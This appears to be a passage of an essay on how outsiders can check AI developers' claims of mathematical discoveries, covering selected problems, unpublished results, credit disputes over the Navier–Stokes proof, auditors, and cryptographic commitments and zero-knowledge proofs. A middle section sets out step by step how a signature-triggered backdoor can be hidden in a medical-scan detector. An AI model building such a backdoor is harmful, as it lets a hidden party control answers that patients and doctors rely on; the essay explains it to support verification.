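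Knowing the number of problems isn't enough if the developer, or the model, can choose easy ones. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

The remedy is for someone else to choose the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes its collection of open problems as a kind of "denominator" for AI results in mathematics. First Proof provided a smaller set of ten problems, and OpenAI published its attempts at all of them. Even then, outsiders may not know how many tries each problem took. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, siliconreckoner quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry.

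### Results that stay private

The argument also assumes that the developer publishes the output, because nobody outside the company can check a claim about unpublished results. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not name them until the following month, according to IBTimes Australia. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* describes a later interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "We do. Of course." when asked whether the company had more unpublished breakthroughs.

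Sometimes a developer has a good reason to wait, because publishing an unfinished result shifts work onto readers. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on fluid equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, told NPR that OpenAI had forced him to publish his own results before they were ready by rushing out its Navier–Stokes result. A delay also does not permanently weaken the check. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean files that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted. OpenAI's announcement, dated the same day as the article, came with a paper and Lean code, so readers could soon check both. Until a developer publishes, readers should treat a claim as undecided, as they did with the Yang–Mills proof while five physicists had the text.

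Other results may be too dangerous to publish, such as a practical way to break a cipher that banks use. The developer could show the method to a few trusted experts, but everyone else would have to rely on their word. Outsiders can test some methods directly. If a developer claims to factor large numbers quickly, outsiders can multiply pairs of large primes, send in the products and ask for the factors. The factors are easy to check and don't reveal how the developer found them. The outsiders must choose the numbers themselves, because anyone can produce a huge number with known factors.

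Outsiders with access to the model could sometimes regenerate a result that the developer has withheld. If the result is dangerous, that is a reason to keep the model closed.

### Properties nobody tested

People often use a result for more than the claim they checked. A program may sort every test list correctly and also copy the data to somebody else's computer. A trained model can also have hidden behavior like this, but a proof or a pair of factors cannot.

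Suppose a closed model produces a smaller model that detects cancer in scans. Outsiders test the smaller model on 10,000 scans and find it is right 97% of the time. This is good evidence of its accuracy on similar scans, but not evidence that it has no backdoor, meaning a secret way for its maker to control the answer.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to hide a backdoor with a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody can feasibly forge one. Applied to the scans, the method would work roughly like this:

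1. The maker trains an ordinary detector.
2. The maker adds a component that reads tiny details of each scan, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness, and checks whether they contain a valid signature for the rest of the image.
3. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the maker has chosen. Otherwise it gives the ordinary answer.

An outsider who can only run the model would notice nothing unless they found a scan with a valid signature. If each image has only one valid signature, 128 bits long, the chance that a random scan contains it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Someone who tested a billion random scans a second for a billion years would almost certainly not find one. Choosing the scans more cleverly wouldn't help either, because finding one that works would amount to forging a signature.

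Someone reading the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. But for certain models built from randomly chosen features, the paper constructs a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights and training data. The maker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper calls the stronger result a proof of concept, and that result doesn't cover every kind of model or show that any developer has planted such a backdoor.

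The theorem limits what outsiders can learn from access to a model as well as from its outputs. Even with access to the closed model, or to the detector it produced, they might not find the backdoor. They could guard against this particular attack by retraining the detector with their own random numbers, but they would need the data and the training procedure. The detector's origin matters here because it bears on properties that no practical test covers.

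### New to whom?

Some claims are partly about the model. For example, "our AI discovered this theorem by itself" is a claim about what the AI had read and who helped it, as well as whether the theorem is true.

One kind of novelty is being new to the literature, which outsiders can check by searching it. Thomas Bloom did not need access to GPT-5 to correct OpenAI's October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems, because the solutions were in published papers. One earlier paper can refute such a claim, while a search that finds nothing only makes the claim more plausible. A few months later, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. He cautioned that many of these problems had never received systematic attention.

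A formal proof does not help determine whether earlier work was properly credited. One of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 concerned sofic groups, and Lean had accepted its proof. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Fournier-Facio objected that the company's initial press release had ignored two recent papers showing that people were already making progress on the problem. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier ideas properly in their paper, and he blamed the publicity around it.

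A result can also be new to the model, meaning the model worked it out rather than recalled it. In June 2026 an international group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to the University of Edinburgh, one of the questions behind it is how to tell whether an AI-generated proof is truly new or a clever reformulation. Answering this requires the training data, or problems whose solutions could not have been in it. Such problems are hard to find. The First Proof team chose problems from its own unpublished work, yet a sketch of one proof was in an archived copy of a team member's website, and a nearly identical proof of another already existed.

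### The Navier–Stokes drafts

It is also hard to establish how much people helped. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization "cannot validate the methods". Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* explains that he meant the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Graders can mark a solution without knowing whether it was the model's first attempt or the best of many.

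A more serious dispute followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months putting unpublished drafts of closely related work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had a Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the pair's approach and whether their private Codex material had played a role. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

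OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The following evening it gave *The New York Times* a stronger statement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes August, when the pair made their main progress. Taken literally, the statement doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts or Buckmaster's earlier ones.

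The published proofs are weak evidence of whether the model learned from the drafts. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model had solved the related Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. That similarity could come from the drafts. But Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published, so agents that had read only the public papers might well have arrived at the same method. Buckmaster was also suspicious because hardly anyone else was working on the version with an outside force, but OpenAI says it assigned all four versions to different groups of agents. The Euler results slightly favour OpenAI, because the model proved a different version from the one in the drafts, which would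 have been less likely if it had learned from them.

Lean would give the same result whether or not the drafts had contributed. Inspecting the weights probably wouldn't reveal whether they had either, because a few documents among an enormous number need not leave a recognisable trace. An auditor would need the training data, the prompts and the agents' logs. Finding the drafts there would show that OpenAI had them, but their absence would be convincing only if the auditor could confirm that the records were complete.

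OpenAI's own account, which is the only source outsiders have, shows that people did more than state the problem. They chose the versions, moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratories can test what the enzymes do without access to Claude. An outsider would need the conversations to test the group's account of who contributed what. The group may have its own copy, but only the developer has a full record of the training data.

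### Records and auditors

Peter Woit argues in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to explain in detail how they got the result. He wants to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, what the prompts were and when it sent them. He also quotes the advisory group that OpenAI consults, which asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

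The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper in which the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. Keeping such a detailed record takes time, and readers still have to trust that he left nothing out. The record also can't show what was in GPT-5's training data, because Schmitt doesn't have that data.

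Independent auditors can see more. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data. They will assess safety, not mathematical credit, but investigating the drafts would require much the same access. OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement, but people without that access still couldn't repeat the check.

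### What cryptography can prove

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, which uses a hash function to turn a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 characters. Nobody can feasibly find another file that gives the same string, so a developer can publish the string today and the file next year, and anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed. For a short answer, the developer has to add a long random string before hashing, because otherwise readers could hash every likely answer until one matched.

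Commitments take almost no effort. OpenAI could have published a hash of its list of 4,000 problems before the evaluation and the list itself afterwards, which would have shown that it hadn't dropped the problems that went badly. It could still have tried the problems in private first, or committed to 20 different lists and revealed only the one with the best results. Outsiders can rule out the use of multiple lists if all commitments have to appear in one public register. Researchers can also use commitments to show that they had a draft by a certain date, but not that somebody else copied it.

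A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a developer claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but wants to keep the colouring secret:

1. The developer swaps the three colours around at random and publishes a separate commitment to each country's colour.
2. The checker picks a border.
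3. The developer opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the checker confirms that the colours differ.

If the map has ten borders and the colouring is wrong, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, so each round has at least a 1 in 10 chance of exposing the developer. The chance that the error goes undetected for 200 rounds is at most 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or less than one in a billion. The checker learns nothing about the colouring because the developer swaps the colours before every round.

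In principle, one can turn any claim with a short certificate into a colouring problem like this. Practical systems use more efficient methods and produce a single file that anyone can check. Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, the kind of result that may be too dangerous to publish.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) lets someone who has a Lean proof of a public statement convince others that the proof exists without revealing it. A developer could use such a system to support a theorem whose proof it withholds. But zkPi does not support some features of Lean, including quotient types, which many proofs in Mathlib need. The computation also grows with the length of the proof, and recent AI-generated proofs run to a million lines or more. Readers would still have to check that the formal statement matches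 the claim, and mathematicians would not learn why the theorem is true.

A developer could also commit to a model's weights and prove in zero knowledge that the model produced a certain output from a certain prompt. This is expensive because proving a computation typically takes far more work than doing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search cost an estimated $6 million to $10 million. If proving every step multiplied that by 1,000, the total would be $6 billion to $10 billion.

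Such a proof would show that the model produced the text, but not that it worked out the content itself. A developer could paste a mathematician's draft into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and the proof would still be valid. The developer would therefore have to make the prompt public. They would also have to fix in advance the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, or they could rerun the model until it gave a suitable answer. To show that a draft wasn't in the training data, the developer would have to prove something about the whole training run, which is a much larger computation.

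### Which questions need which access

The table lists the least access that would let outsiders answer each question, assuming they have the necessary expertise and equipment.

| Question | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Is this construction valid, or this formal theorem proved? | The published file |
| Is this proof in ordinary language right? | The text and enough independent referees; knowing the model's error rate reduces the number |
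| What share of a release is wrong? | The outputs, with experts grading a random sample |
| How often does the model succeed? | Its answers to every problem in a set that others fixed in advance |
| Is a prediction right when nobody can measure the answer? | The model's record on similar cases, from query access or blind tests, and enough about its training data to judge the similarity |
| Is a withheld theorem true? | The proof, or a zero-knowledge proof of the formal statement |
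| Does a trained model published as a result have a backdoor? | Control over its training; its weights may not be enough |
| Is the result new to the literature? | The result and the literature |
| Did the model recall the result or work it out? | The training data, prompts and logs |
| How much did people help? | Complete prompts and logs, and an auditor who can confirm that they are complete |
| Did the model learn from somebody's private drafts? | The training data and the agents' logs |
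| Did this particular model produce this output? | The weights, prompt and random numbers to rerun it, or a zero-knowledge proof |
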